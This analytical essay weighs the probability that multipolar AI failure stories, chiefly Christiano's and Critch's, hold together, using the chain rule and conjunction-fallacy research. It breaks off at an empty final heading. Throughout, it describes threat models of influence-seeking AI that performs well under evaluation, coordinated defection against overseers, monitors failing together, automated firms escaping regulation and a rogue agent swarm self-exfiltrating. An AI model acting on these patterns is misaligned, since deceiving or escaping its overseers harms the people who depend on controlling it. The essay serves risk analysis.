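# Multipolar AI failure stories: how likely is it that all their premises hold together?

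## The four premises and the rules for combining their probabilities

Multipolar AI failure stories describe how many AI systems, run by many companies and governments, could together cause humanity to lose control of its future or die out. No single system or owner seizes power in these stories. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote an early and influential one, *What failure looks like* (2019), to correct the stereotype of one malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

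A typical story of this kind relies on four premises: many owners hold powerful AI, the AI systems have independent goals, regulation stays weak, and the technology advances over years rather than overnight. All four together cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Giving each premise a 50% chance and multiplying yields about 6%, which makes the story look unlikely. Defenders of the stories reply that the premises tend to occur together. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the pressure to keep up with competitors drives every step, because companies that decline to automate fall behind, and so do countries that regulate strictly. If one cause produces most of the premises, all four together may be only a little less likely than one alone. Whether one cause does so is an empirical question, and posing it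 properly requires exact premises and a few rules of probability.

### Polarity, takeoff and two families of story

A multipolar outcome is a future shaped by many powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, none of them dominant. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or actor dominates all others. The AI Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Multipolar Scenarios* cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the idea. It defines a multipolar scenario more loosely, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would also cover the present day.

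Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A slow takeoff lasts years and a fast one days to months, though Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a "slow" takeoff in which the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within years. In Cotra's sketch of the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, before physical technology has improved much. The entry *ai takeoff* on the forum LessWrong likewise counts minutes, days or months as a "hard" takeoff. So although four years is a short time for a legislature, a story that unfolds over four years is a slow-takeoff story.

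Takeoff speed and polarity are separate questions. Critch lays them out as a grid and tells multipolar stories for both slow and fast takeoffs, so a slow takeoff is an additional premise rather than part of the meaning of "multipolar". Many of the stories include it to allow time for AI to spread through the economy before anything goes wrong.

In an influence-seeking story, AI systems gain power because seeking influence helped them succeed in training and deployment. Christiano argues that a system that wants influence has a strong reason to perform well while people are evaluating it, so training will reward both that system and one that simply does its job. Such systems spread through businesses, police forces and armies, and a shock such as a war or a cyberattack may then set off failures from which people cannot recover.

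In a competitive-erosion story, people and institutions gradually hand control to AI because those who hold back fall behind their competitors. Critch imagines companies that automate their management and engineering and end up trading mostly with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that humans could lose their influence even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI is overtly hostile.

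### Stating the premises

Phrases like "weak regulation" are too vague to carry a probability. The following versions are narrower.

1. Many owners: throughout the takeoff, several companies or governments hold powerful AI systems, and none of them can overrule the rest.
2. Independent goals: many of these AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend.
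3. Weak regulation: throughout the takeoff, the governments of the countries where most of the AI operates do not enforce binding limits on how fast owners deploy it or how much authority they give it.
4. Slow takeoff: the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI takes years.

The premise about owners concerns who controls the systems, and doesn't specify how many different systems there are, since a thousand firms can run copies of one model.

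The regulation premise describes what governments do, regardless of what happens afterwards. If "weak" meant "too weak to prevent the catastrophe", the premise would already contain the conclusion, and anyone who doubted the catastrophe would have to call regulation strong. In one of Critch's variants, governments demand regular, detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the strict ones either loosen theirs too or decline. Regulation in this variant is still weak in the sense above, even though the regulators are busy.

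Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual decline rely on more assumptions than they state. In Jedlička's reading, they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted, include only feedback that reinforces the danger, and portray a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, mobilise and push back, so Jedlička concludes that the future is unlikely to unfold exactly as these stories describe. The regulation premise covers part of this objection, since a successful protest movement would usually want enforceable limits. But a wave of strikes or a consumer revolt could slow AI down without any new law, so a story in which no such resistance succeeds has a fifth premise, even if it is unstated.

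### Independent goals and independent premises

The premise about goals is ambiguous. "Independent" may mean that goals differ from one AI system to another, or that they differ from what the owners intended. Neither implies the other. If a thousand companies run copies of the same model, and training has left that model with a drive to gain influence, all the copies share a goal that their owners did not intend. If each company's system instead serves that company faithfully, the systems' goals differ as the companies' interests do, but no system is misaligned.

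The definition above uses misalignment because the influence-seeking story requires it. Variety among goals, by contrast, might even make people safer, since AI systems with conflicting aims could expose one another. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, in both good and bad futures. If so, the danger depends on whether the monitors fail at the same time as the systems they watch. The worrying case is a population of AI systems whose goals are all unintended and all alike.

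Statistical independence concerns claims rather than the goals of AI systems. Two premises are statistically independent when learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. AI systems could have independent goals in both of the senses above even if the premise that they do is strongly correlated with another premise, such as the premise that regulation is weak.

### The chain rule

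The joint probability of several premises, the probability that all of them are true, follows from the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A is true. A fourth premise D adds the factor P(D given A and B and C). The order of the premises does not affect the result, so a forecaster can start with whichever is easiest to judge.

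Plain multiplication, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), replaces each conditional probability with an unconditional one. This is valid when the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of the earlier ones does not change the probability of the next. Checking the premises two at a time is not enough to establish independence. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the claims "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the two coins match" each have a probability of 1/2, and any two of them are independent. Plain multiplication gives 1/8 for all three, but the right answer is 1/4, because the coins always match when both show heads.

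Takeoff speed and ownership are a more relevant example. In Christiano's 2019 story, AI is used broadly across society, which he notes is less likely the faster takeoff is. If, for illustration, the chance of slow takeoff is 60%, and the chance of many owners is 60% overall but 80% if takeoff is slow, then the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Multiplying the two 60% figures would give only 36%.

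Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities can also give too high a result. The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a full deck, without putting any back, is 1 in 270,725, because each ace drawn leaves fewer in the deck. Multiplying the first card's 1/13 chance by itself for all four draws gives about 1 in 28,600, more than nine times the true chance. Premises about AI can likewise make each other less likely. For instance, if having many owners tended to alarm governments into strict regulation, multiplying would overstate how often "many owners" and "weak regulation" hold together.

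### How far the joint probability can move

If premises A and B each have a probability of 60%, each is true in 60 of 100 equally likely futures. Since 60 plus 60 exceeds 100 by 20, both must be true in at least 20 futures. They are both true in at most 60, which happens when they are true in the same futures. The joint probability can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and it is 36% only if the premises are independent. In the chain rule, this means P(B given A) can range from one third to 1.

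The range widens with more premises. The upper limit is always the probability of the least likely premise. The lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of premises, or zero if the result is negative.

| Premises at 60% each | Lowest possible joint probability | If all are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 22% | 60% |
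| 4 | 0% | 13% | 60% |

If a forecaster assigns 60% to each of the four premises, the probability that all four hold could still be anywhere from 0% to 60%. To narrow that range, the forecaster must also judge how the premises affect one another's probability, and any worked calculation depends on those judgments.

People are bad at combining probabilities by intuition. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied violations of the conjunction rule, which is that two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone, whether or not they are independent. They described a woman named Linda as outspoken, a former philosophy student, and deeply concerned with social justice. The great majority of their subjects ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The added detail fit Linda better, and people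 mistook the better fit for a higher probability. People make the same error in forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both that suspension and an invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates. Practice may not correct the error. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), more experience with the separate events brought the order of people's estimates closer to the true order but did not reduce the overestimation.

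This research gives a sceptic good reason to distrust how convincing a vivid story about automated companies feels, but it does not show that the joint probability is low. A defender who puts each of the four premises at 60% and all four together at 50% breaks no rule, provided the defender can explain why the premises are so closely linked. A defender who puts each at 60% but all four together at 65% has made the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman described. Yudkowsky named an error in the other direction, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying badly judged stage probabilities.

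### The story and the catastrophe

An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of several premises to be true, and disjunctive if any one of several routes can lead to it. Suppose a catastrophe has three possible routes with a 10% chance each. Its probability is at least 10% and at most 30%, and about 27% if the routes are independent. Adding routes tends to raise an outcome's probability, while adding premises tends to lower it. Correlation matters in both cases. For example, three routes that all depend on the same doubtful assumption may make the outcome hardly more likely than one route would.

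A multipolar failure story is conjunctive as its author tells it. The catastrophe at the end of the story need not be. Its probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises) × P(catastrophe given all premises) + P(not all premises) × P(catastrophe given not all premises)

Suppose the four premises have a 15% chance of all holding, and catastrophe has a 50% chance if they do and a 10% chance if at least one fails. The total probability of catastrophe is then 7.5% plus 8.5%, or 16%. In this invented example, catastrophe is slightly more likely than all four premises holding, and more than half of the risk comes from futures in which at least one premise fails.

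Christiano writes of his own account that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." If takeoff is fast enough, he expects events to look more like the stereotype of AI catastrophe he set out to correct, with much the same underlying problems arising inside one AI laboratory rather than across the world. If the slow-takeoff premise fails, his story would be wrong, but much of his worry would still apply.

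Either a fast or a slow takeoff can be framed as the conjunctive claim. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, treats a rapid rise past human ability as disjunctive, because greater speed, mathematical skill or ease of scaling up with more hardware could each be enough. On this view, the conjunctive claim is that AI will stay near the human level in science long enough for society to adapt, since every one of those advantages has to fail to carry it further. If MIRI is right, the slow-takeoff premise is less likely than it sounds. That would make most multipolar stories less likely and a unipolar catastrophe more likely, and their combined probability could rise.

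Not everything in a story is a premise, either. In his 2023 talk, Christiano presented the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, and said that removing almost any one element would still leave some risk. He thought each element made the situation a little worse. Multiplying the probabilities of such elements treats them as necessary when they only add to the risk, and it gives only the probability of that exact scenario, which Christiano never claimed was high.

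## Christiano's story of influence-seeking AI systems

*What failure looks like* describes two problems that Christiano expected to interact. Part I concerns AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure, and Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence. In his account, both problems arise if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

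### Part I: getting what people can measure

Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it needs results that someone can score. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to get better at helping Bob judge whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap in performance between tasks that people can score and tasks that they can't.

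Companies, police forces and legislatures would then give their AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they really want. A stand-in such as the number of reported crimes works for a while, until the AI lowers the number by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. People patch problems like this as they notice them. Eventually the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning, and the AI systems that take it over need measurable targets of their own. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he later wrote a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

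The post barely explains why people could not reverse the process. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons. Anyone who stops using the AI loses out to competitors, people who profit from it lobby against limits, and honest observers disagree about whether the change is bad. These three pressures might only delay a remedy, but the process becomes irreversible if society can no longer function without the AI systems, or if the systems themselves resist correction. One of Clarke's historical parallels is the British colonisation of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, trade made people better off at first, and the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict.

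Christiano gives most weight to resistance by the AI systems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, people would have no other options, and the workforce could stop them from undoing the change. A reader's comment under *What failure looks like* quotes his later remark that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes locked in. If so, Part I becomes a permanent catastrophe mainly through the behaviour described in Part II.

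### Part II: selecting for influence

Training tries out an enormous number of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well, even if they seek influence. In a reply to a reader, Christiano gave the example of a policy that earns good scores now because it wants paperclips in the very long run.

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals matches what its developers intend. But training changes policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found this only partly reassuring, because a capable system with an imperfect grasp of its task might improve its score as much by wanting influence a little more as by understanding the task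 better. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the comments that influence-seeking may require extra computation, in which case training that penalises computation would partly suppress it. More recently, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* has extended the worry from AI systems that want reward to a wider family of motivations that do well under selection.

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems". They work only while the overseer understands more than the system it oversees. When the overseers are themselves AI systems, training can produce influence-seekers among them too. Rewarding systems that seem honest also makes seeming honest the best way to gain influence.

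For a long time the influence-seekers make themselves useful, though occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, for example. Christiano worried that people might not respond until they had a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures they might never get a medium-sized one. People have since had a clear warning, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) includes the remark that this might be the clearest warning shot anyone ever gets, but governments may still not act on it.

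The story ends in what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". A shock such as a war causes a few automated systems to go wrong. Their failure worsens the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions they never met in training, and frightened people make mistakes too. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. Afterwards, people face many powerful systems that they probably can't get rid of.

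### Why the systems must fail together

One misbehaving system poses little threat in this world because, as Christiano said in his 2023 talk, plenty of other AI systems would oppose it or alert people to it. A serious threat therefore requires many systems to turn against their owners at about the same time, which almost never happens if their failures are independent. If a thousand important systems each had an independent 1% chance of turning in a given week, about ten would turn in a typical week, and the chance of fifty or more turning in the same week would be less than one in a billion billion.

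Christiano's explanation of how AI systems could turn against humans together resembles the logic of a coup. Every system behaves well while takeover looks hopeless, because the others would crush a rebel, but has a reason to join once takeover looks feasible, because the others will join too. A war can make takeover look feasible by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few early defectors can have the same effect if their behaviour persuades other systems that human control is failing.

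Commenting on the 2019 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, yet nobody expects it. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that during China's warlord era many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement among themselves. Dai thought today's leaders hold back because a coup would gain them little. Ngo responded that joint action seems difficult if each AI system has about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each has about as much as a country.

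By Ngo's reasoning, spreading AI across more owners could make the final collapse less likely, unless the owners all run similar systems. This is awkward for Christiano's story, which is set in a world where AI is broadly deployed.

The systems don't need identical goals. One might want money and another might want to avoid modification, and both could gain from a breakdown of human control. But a drive for influence has to be common among them, and the timing of their actions has to be linked. If "independent goals" means that each system acts without any relation to the others, the premise contradicts the ending. The premise fits only if it means goals that the owners did not intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that even modest, separate motives could develop into more coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, for instance because the systems share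 context.

### The four premises, one by one

The story requires **independent goals**. Part II could not happen without misaligned systems. Part I needs only a weaker version of the premise, because its systems pursue targets that people chose. Its police system still counts as misaligned under the definition used here, because nobody intended it to suppress complaints. Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

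**Having many owners helps the story.** Competition among countries explains why those that slow down fall behind, and a large automated economy gives influence-seekers more places to operate. Yet Christiano wrote that the concern holds whether the dangerous reasoning happens in a single computer or across a whole economy. Dai proposed a variant in which AI-run companies merge until one AI controls a country's entire economy and then overpowers humanity. Christiano replied that this would change the detailed picture but not the broad outline, so he would still regard it as essentially his story even if many owners became one partway through.

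**Weak regulation helps the story and is close to required for it as written.** In Part I, people impose ad hoc restrictions and some states "really put on the brakes", but nobody makes a large and lasting effort to reduce dependence on AI. Christiano found it hard to see how people could survive the final collapse without such an effort. If limits were binding but too loose, the premise of weak regulation would be false but the story would still hold. Regulation also weakens as the story goes on, because companies optimising for profit end up capturing regulators. As a small present-day example, Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. Treating weak regulation as a starting condition unrelated to the other premises would therefore count part of the same process twice.

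Christiano's story is set in a **slow takeoff**, but the danger does not depend on one. He wrote that the problems are worse when progress is fast and that he was "scared even if we have several years". He explained in the comments that he chose a business-as-usual setting so that readers could separate objections to any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as fast takeoff or war. Since slow takeoff is a concession to sceptics, multiplying the risk by its probability would understate the risk.

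Christiano conceded to another commenter that even Part I, the slow version of the story, could look brief to an onlooker. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it is unclear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

### What the details are worth

Christiano describes several ways the catastrophe might happen. The collapse might be violent, military leaders might give an order that nobody carries out, or influence-seekers might gain control legally. He then says that any precise vision of catastrophe is "highly unlikely." But he is prepared to defend the more general claim that things probably won't go well if machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people cannot select against them.

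Those two conditions are the ones to assign probabilities to, because a different trigger or a different amount of visible destruction would not save anyone. If a collapse were certain, but three independent details of it could each turn out in four equally likely ways, there would be 64 possible versions, each with a probability of less than 2%. A critic who scored the published version on those details would call it very improbable, but would not learn how likely a collapse was.

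The arithmetic above doesn't apply to a story with few details, but such a story also gives a doubter very little to check. Ngo later went back to the post looking for concrete examples of influence-seeking AI and came away less confident in the scenario. He could not tell whether a failure becomes irrecoverable only once AI controls armies or as soon as it controls basic infrastructure, or how well the systems would have to cooperate.

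### Does the story need robot armies?

The researcher Carl Shulman thought Christiano's wording misled readers about the ending. An article in Vox had presented Part I as a future of human irrelevance rather than extinction. As Shulman understood the scenarios, AI systems end up controlling or creating the military force that matters, and then dispossess humans, who could not fight back even if united. Christiano agreed with much of this. He had meant control of the military as a central example of "influence", and he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected failure to come before AI could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to fail. He also feared that emphasizing military force would make human unity look like a solution when it would only buy time.

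Military control adds a premise only if it has to come before the catastrophe. If AI systems gain the upper hand by other means and build their armies later, the armies are a consequence and don't make the story less likely. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, imagined a takeover of this kind, mostly through persuasion and manipulation, with physical force as an afterthought. But in Christiano's bloodless variant, the army is already heavily automated when it ignores its orders. That version needs the further premise that governments let AI run so much of their armed forces that they can't take back control.

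Some people who take AI risk seriously would reject that premise. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that recent incidents with AI agents warrant serious concern but argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many suggest. Anyone who agrees would add a factor to the chain rule for the versions that depend on armies. That factor should be conditional, because automated armies are much more likely in a world where rival states already rely on AI for most of their economies.

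### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano now describes a faster danger that could begin inside one company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published in September, he wrote that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He estimated the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and said these numbers were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. By November his estimate had risen, and in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) he said that the risk of AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical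 results in about a month.

Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises the scenario from that interview. A rogue swarm of agents takes control of the company that built it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. This is close to the single-lab version that Christiano mentioned in passing in 2019. The scenario still involves misaligned goals, but no longer includes years of broad deployment.

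Competition is still part of Christiano's story. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that, in lectures in Toronto in November, he warned of a "race to the bottom among AI developers". He was especially worried that the United States might judge further development unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology. In this version, rival owners matter because they make it hard to stop development, even if a single system does the damage.

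It is debatable how much Christiano's views have changed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have outlined in 2016, except for its timing. That would fit Christiano's explanation that in 2019 he chose the gradual setting partly for the sake of argument.

Christiano's opinion of takeoff speed seems to have shifted. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives Christiano's definition of slow takeoff as the economy doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports hearing from Christiano that he now considers this only 40% likely. The report is second-hand, and his 10% covers takeover by any route. Still, a forecaster who multiplied the four premises together would have lowered their risk estimate as slow takeoff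 became less likely, while Christiano's own estimate of the near-term danger was going up.

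## Critch's story of automated companies that outgrow human control

Christiano's story depends on AI systems that seek influence. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader and MIRI research fellow, instead set out to describe how humanity could die out without any single culprit, because many companies each do what the market rewards. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells one main story, the Production Web, then retells it several times with different details but the same ending.

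### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants study a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the assistants can manage staff directly and even settle conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over some chief executives' jobs. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind.

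The most automated companies negotiate faster and make more deals, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. One of them then develops an assistant for engineers, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous severance pay.

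Each company now aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own sector. Its true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters trained to yield productive business practices during the early boom. Goods are cheap and plentiful. The companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help because antitrust policy is based on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well.

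Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody is left.

The second and third versions of the story change some details, but no one survives in either. In the second, engineers lose their jobs first. The original software is a coding assistant, which some companies use to build automated negotiators. An assistant for managers arrives later. In the third version, the banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, so the companies never need to abandon them.

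### Robust agent-agnostic processes

These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

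In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them, so the economy keeps moving towards automation even if some of its members resist.

If this is right, shutting down one dangerous company achieves little, because a competitor takes its place. Critch recommends working both on individual AI systems and on the pressure, by making competition milder and cooperation easier. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. For instance, he favours market-like competition to find regulatory solutions, which might keep pace with the technology better than a single regulator could.

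### Why the steps don't simply multiply

As with Christiano's story, multiplying the probabilities of all the steps would give only the probability of one version of the story. The ending doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or on what happens to the banks, so these details shouldn't count as premises. The essential premise is that competition keeps shifting control from people to machines until people can't take it back.

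Critch also stresses that regulators only have to fall behind eventually for companies to outgrow human control. Suppose the companies have a 20% chance each year of permanently escaping oversight. They would then have an 89% chance of escaping within ten years, so a forecast that covered only the year named in a story would miss most of the risk.

However, repeated chances can also help humanity. Suppose governments have a 10% chance each year of agreeing on lasting limits, and that whichever comes first, an agreement or the companies' escape, is permanent. The companies then escape in only about two thirds of futures, however many years pass. Critch's argument is strongest if people can slow the process only temporarily and can't reverse it. His story explains why reversal would be hard, since people come to depend on the companies, but it gives less reason to think that a good agreement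 couldn't last.

The strength of the pressure toward efficiency is also open to doubt. A reviewer who admired the post and assigned it to every researcher they mentored objected that it assumes too much efficiency. In Critch's stories, a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Real companies with a secure market position can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. Every version of the story depends on the same pressure, so weaker pressure would make all of them less likely, and adding more variants doesn't answer the objection.

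### The fast versions

Critch also varies the takeoff speed. In his "flash economy" version, a fictional company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use it to build software-run organisations that search the web for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can deal with human institutions extremely reliably, and many have started their own AI research programmes. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, selected to make those companies more willing to do business. By day 150, the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company.

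In the second half of the year, one of these organisations starts building free houses and eventually completes 100,000 a day. Homeowners receive cars and yachts to deter them from supporting regulation. Worried officials struggle to coordinate a response because the organisations seem so beneficial. Early in the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day until its resources run out. Even if every factory lasted only one day, a single factory would have nearly ten million descendants in the tenth generation.

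The takeover lasts more than a year, but much of the growth in AI ability happens in the first few months, so this is a fast-takeoff story in the sense used here. Critch takes no position on how quickly such events could unfold, but he argues that self-copying factories are more likely with many competing owners than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

In his other fast story, Flash War, the disaster comes instead from two countries relying on threats to deter threats. Each builds AI systems to detect attacks and promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One day a system malfunctions, and everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or misinformed officials give the order.

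The Production Web therefore doesn't need a slow takeoff, and a slow takeoff may even make it less likely. One commenter pointed out that governments would have to spend years missing chances to shut the companies down in the slow versions, but much less time in the fast ones. The commenter still thought slowness would help less here than in stories about a single AI system.

### Regulation that competition weakens

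In the first version of the Production Web, regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. In the version with automated banks, strict countries must loosen their rules or decline, because lenient countries attract the companies and their output, exports and services grow rapidly. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

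Weak regulation is therefore partly a result of having many owners. If Critch is right, a forecaster who has already assumed many owners should give weak regulation a higher probability than they would without that assumption. But the mechanism requires several countries, not just several companies. If one country hosted all the powerful AI companies, the premise of many owners could still be true, but the companies would have no rival government to move to.

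Shulman, replying to Critch in the comments, thought there were already few enough great powers for them to make a deal. He put the combined GDP of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore impose limits, bear a large cost and remain ahead of everyone else. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and they had avoided nuclear war with one another. Shulman accepted that the situation could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the superpowers.

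Critch notes that competition has sometimes produced races to the top in safety standards, depending on the industry. So the banks version of his story shows that competition can weaken regulation, but not that it usually will. Shulman is optimistic because he expects leaders to act when their AI advisers honestly warn them of the danger, but this requires the advisers to be aligned.

### Christiano's objection

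In the same comments, Christiano raised a related problem about companies whose AI really does try to serve their shareholders. Such a company will automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as any rival. Christiano argued that competition explains this behaviour but not what happens to the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, an aligned company would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as other companies work to secure electricity for their factories, and it would explain the situation to its board. He asked Critch to identify the decisions by which an aligned company stops benefiting people.

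Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly so the members can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange a deal. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a nearly perfect score up to a perfect one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

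Christiano replied that this chief executive is clearly misaligned because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, which is what alignment research is meant to prevent. One reader suggested that he and Critch might disagree about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that skips them might be only slightly misaligned at first, but if each one took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, it was seriously misaligned from the start.

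They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his point. He thought keeping people safe and comfortable would take a small part of such an economy's output, so companies that paid for it would hardly fall behind.

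Critch accepted that the disadvantage would be tiny in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them cares only about power and efficiency, and it makes its host more productive by margins too small to alarm anyone. The other culture develops a similar subculture to keep up. The two subcultures then cooperate so well that they overwhelm both host cultures.

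Christiano asked why the automated companies would cooperate so well. An American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate the generosity that the example seems to require. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but companies that serve human interests could make the same bargain. Kosoy similarly argued that if each AI system were aligned with its own user, people could ask these systems to design better ways of cooperating.

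Christiano's argument about fully aligned companies is more convincing than Critch's. Critch explains in detail why companies would automate, but his explanation of why they would destroy their shareholders relies on systems that have drifted from what their owners want. He preferred to call such companies "imperfectly aligned" but accepted the word "misaligned".

The boards in Critch's story are still a useful warning, because a system can follow its instructions without serving the people who gave them. As another commenter noted, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the places where its shareholders live. Its AI might be perfectly aligned with the share price, but this would still be an alignment failure if "aligned" means doing what the owners want overall, which is how Christiano used the word.

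One commenter imagined a variant of Flash War in which military AI systems honestly try to serve their governments but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend commitments to retaliate at once, leaders believe them, and the commitments lead to a war that nobody can stop. This would be a failure of competence, with little or no misalignment. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably hand control to such incompetent systems, since an AI capable enough to run a war should also be able to forecast the risk.

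### Are there two real conjuncts?

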